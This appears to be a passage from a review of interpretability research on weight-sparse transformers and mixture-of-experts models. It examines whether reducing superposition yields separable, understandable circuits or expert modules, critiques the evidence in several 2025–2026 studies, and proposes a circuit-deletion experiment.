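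Their best evidence about the cause comes from changing the width. When they widened a model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it predicted code better and its circuits became smaller, as one would expect if crowding had been tangling them. The two-job network behaves the same way, since its four-unit version removes the interference without needing more connections. But widening the model also left fewer connections per neuron, which could make circuits smaller even if superposition stayed the same.

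Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They doubt that this approach could ever produce a leading model, because computers handle full matrices much more efficiently than scattered nonzero weights. They also had trouble keeping circuits interpretable when models grew beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still describe both limits in their 2026 survey.

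Using a sparse model to explain part of an existing model might take less compute. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with bridges, which convert its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit for choosing between a colon and a new line worked less well. These experiments are preliminary, and they change one signal instead of removing a whole module.

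A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models. But it also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so a weight that a person can explain may still have several functions.

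A pruned circuit may not work in the same way as the complete network. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing everything outside the circuit at its average can't fully establish that it does. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 critique, raises the same doubt.

### Why experts should need less superposition

Adding neurons takes less computation in a mixture-of-experts model. Many of the model's layers contain separate subnetworks, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that this design might reduce the need for superposition.

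Their reasoning starts from the sparsity of features. A layer without superposition needs at least one neuron for each feature, and most of these neurons would be idle on any one input. An ordinary network uses as much computation on idle neurons as on active ones, so packing several features into each neuron saves a lot of computation. A mixture-of-experts model can skip many of the idle neurons. For example, a model with 64 experts of 1,000 neurons each, eight of them active at a time, computes only 8,000 of its 64,000 neurons for each token.

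In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested the prediction by adding experts to the storage model. An ordinary model with 100 features and 20 dimensions had the most superposition. When they divided the same 20 dimensions among four, ten and then 20 experts, the number of features per dimension fell towards one.

In a smaller example, an ordinary model with six dimensions stored 10 of 20 features, and a model with three two-dimensional experts stored 8. Features in different experts didn't interfere, because only one expert was active at a time. Some features within the same expert still overlapped.

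Less superposition again meant worse performance. The ordinary model reconstructed its inputs better at every level of sparsity, with a loss about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues nevertheless suggest in their abstract that such models could become more interpretable "without sacrificing performance". They also use "monosemantic" to mean that a feature has little overlap with others, so their results don't show that individual neurons represent single features.

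Using one expert at a time is also a problem when an input involves two jobs. If each job in the two-job network had its own expert, the router would have to activate both on a mixed input, or one job would get no answer.

### Tests on real mixture-of-experts models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 language models, some mixture-of-experts and some ordinary. They trained probes to detect 58 concepts, including parts of speech and types of code, from the activations of 1 to 64 neurons. In the mixture-of-experts models, the best single neuron often did nearly as well as many neurons, while in the ordinary models a single neuron usually did much worse.

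The difference grew as models used a smaller share of their experts at a time. Mixtral-8x7B, which activates a quarter of its experts, did better than comparable ordinary models but worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6 percent. Total parameter count doesn't seem to explain the result, since OLMoE-1B-7B did better than OLMo-7B, an ordinary model from the same family that has a similar total but uses seven times as many parameters for each token.

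However, the comparison favors the mixture-of-experts models because Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any layer and any expert. A layer with 64 experts gave them 64 chances to find a good neuron, compared with one for an ordinary layer.

Herbst and colleagues also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it, so the router may already have done much of the sorting. If 95 percent of an expert's tokens are examples of a concept, a probe that always outputs "yes" gets an F1 score of about 0.97, where 1 is perfect. They acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter. Running the same probes on all tokens, and on random groups of neurons of the same size in ordinary models, would help separate the router's effect from a real reduction in polysemantic neurons.

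If the router reliably sends one job to one expert, that expert could be a module even if its neurons remain polysemantic. Whether this happens depends on what the experts do.

### Whether experts match recognizable jobs

Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the text where each expert's output was largest. Another model then used each description to distinguish text that strongly activated that expert from text that activated other experts. Most descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Another continues legal and patent citations, and an expert in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

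The researchers tested whether the descriptions reflect what experts contribute to predictions. They had a language model write new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts, then checked the sentences by hand. An expert for idioms, for example, should help predict "room" in "the elephant in the room". In most cases, the expert being tested was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word.

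The chosen expert was inactive 80 percent of the time on sentences written for other experts. This figure alone is weak evidence of specialization because OLMoE activates only eight of the 64 experts in a layer for each token, so an expert picked at random would be inactive on about 87 percent of tokens. The researchers also estimated each expert's direct contribution without deleting any experts, so they didn't establish that the model needs a particular expert or that it would keep its other abilities without that expert.

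Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects such as biology. They divided the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and compared the words each expert promotes with the average for its layer. In late layers, experts differed from the average much more when the clusters were small. But merging clusters can never increase their measure of this difference, so an expert on a broad subject would usually also score higher with small clusters. The descriptions are better evidence for their conclusion.

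*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) finds divisions that are closer to jobs a person would name. It uses the entries of a sparse autoencoder to characterize experts, and reports one expert for Java, one for websites, one for geometry, and one for arithmetic and polynomials. About 87 percent of the explanations sampled for the Java expert concerned Java. Each theme the paper tested accounted for only 1.9 to 6.7 percent of the explanations sampled from the 127 experts other than the one specializing in it.

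These labels describe what an expert represents most strongly, but other experts may contribute to the same ability. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) notes that an expert can take part in several domains. It also cites research suggesting that routing depends on the next token to be processed and the geometry of the activations, so an expert's apparent preference for a subject may have another cause.

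Even a perfectly specialized expert may be too narrow or too broad for an engineer's purposes. Removing the Java expert might remove some knowledge of Java, but removing the ability to program would require finding every expert involved. Some of them, such as one that closes brackets, might also be needed for writing mathematics.

### Clean wiring and separate functions

Golechha and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that dividing the weights is not enough to keep functions apart. They removed many connections between groups, but the groups specialized no more than before. This agrees with Zhang's results on pruned image classifiers and with *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, which calls a fixed notion of specialization based on wiring "likely too simple" for real-world complexity.

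The sparse transformers and mixture-of-experts models give more support to the idea that less sharing leads to clearer parts. Both add neurons as well as restricting how the network uses them. The extra neurons matter because a narrow network has too few to represent its features separately, however its connections are arranged. Superposition fell and interference between experts disappeared in the toy mixture-of-experts models, and the parts of the sparse transformers behind particular tasks became small enough to understand.

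Neither result isolates superposition as the cause. Gao and colleagues restricted activations and connections together, and didn't count how many features their models stored per dimension. They suggest that weight sparsity may not remove superposition completely, and that adding experts could help. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router divides the inputs by design, so an expert could specialize even if superposition inside it didn't fall.

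Researchers could test whether functions are separate using the sparse models and the circuits for the 20 tasks that Gao and colleagues released. They could delete each circuit in turn and test the model on the other 19 tasks, which would give 380 measurements of side effects. Repeating this at several widths, with the number of nonzero weights and the overall loss held as constant as possible, would show whether the functions separate more as the network gets wider. Counting how many features each model can recover per dimension would show whether any improvement in separation followed a fall in superposition or came only from having fewer connections per neuron.
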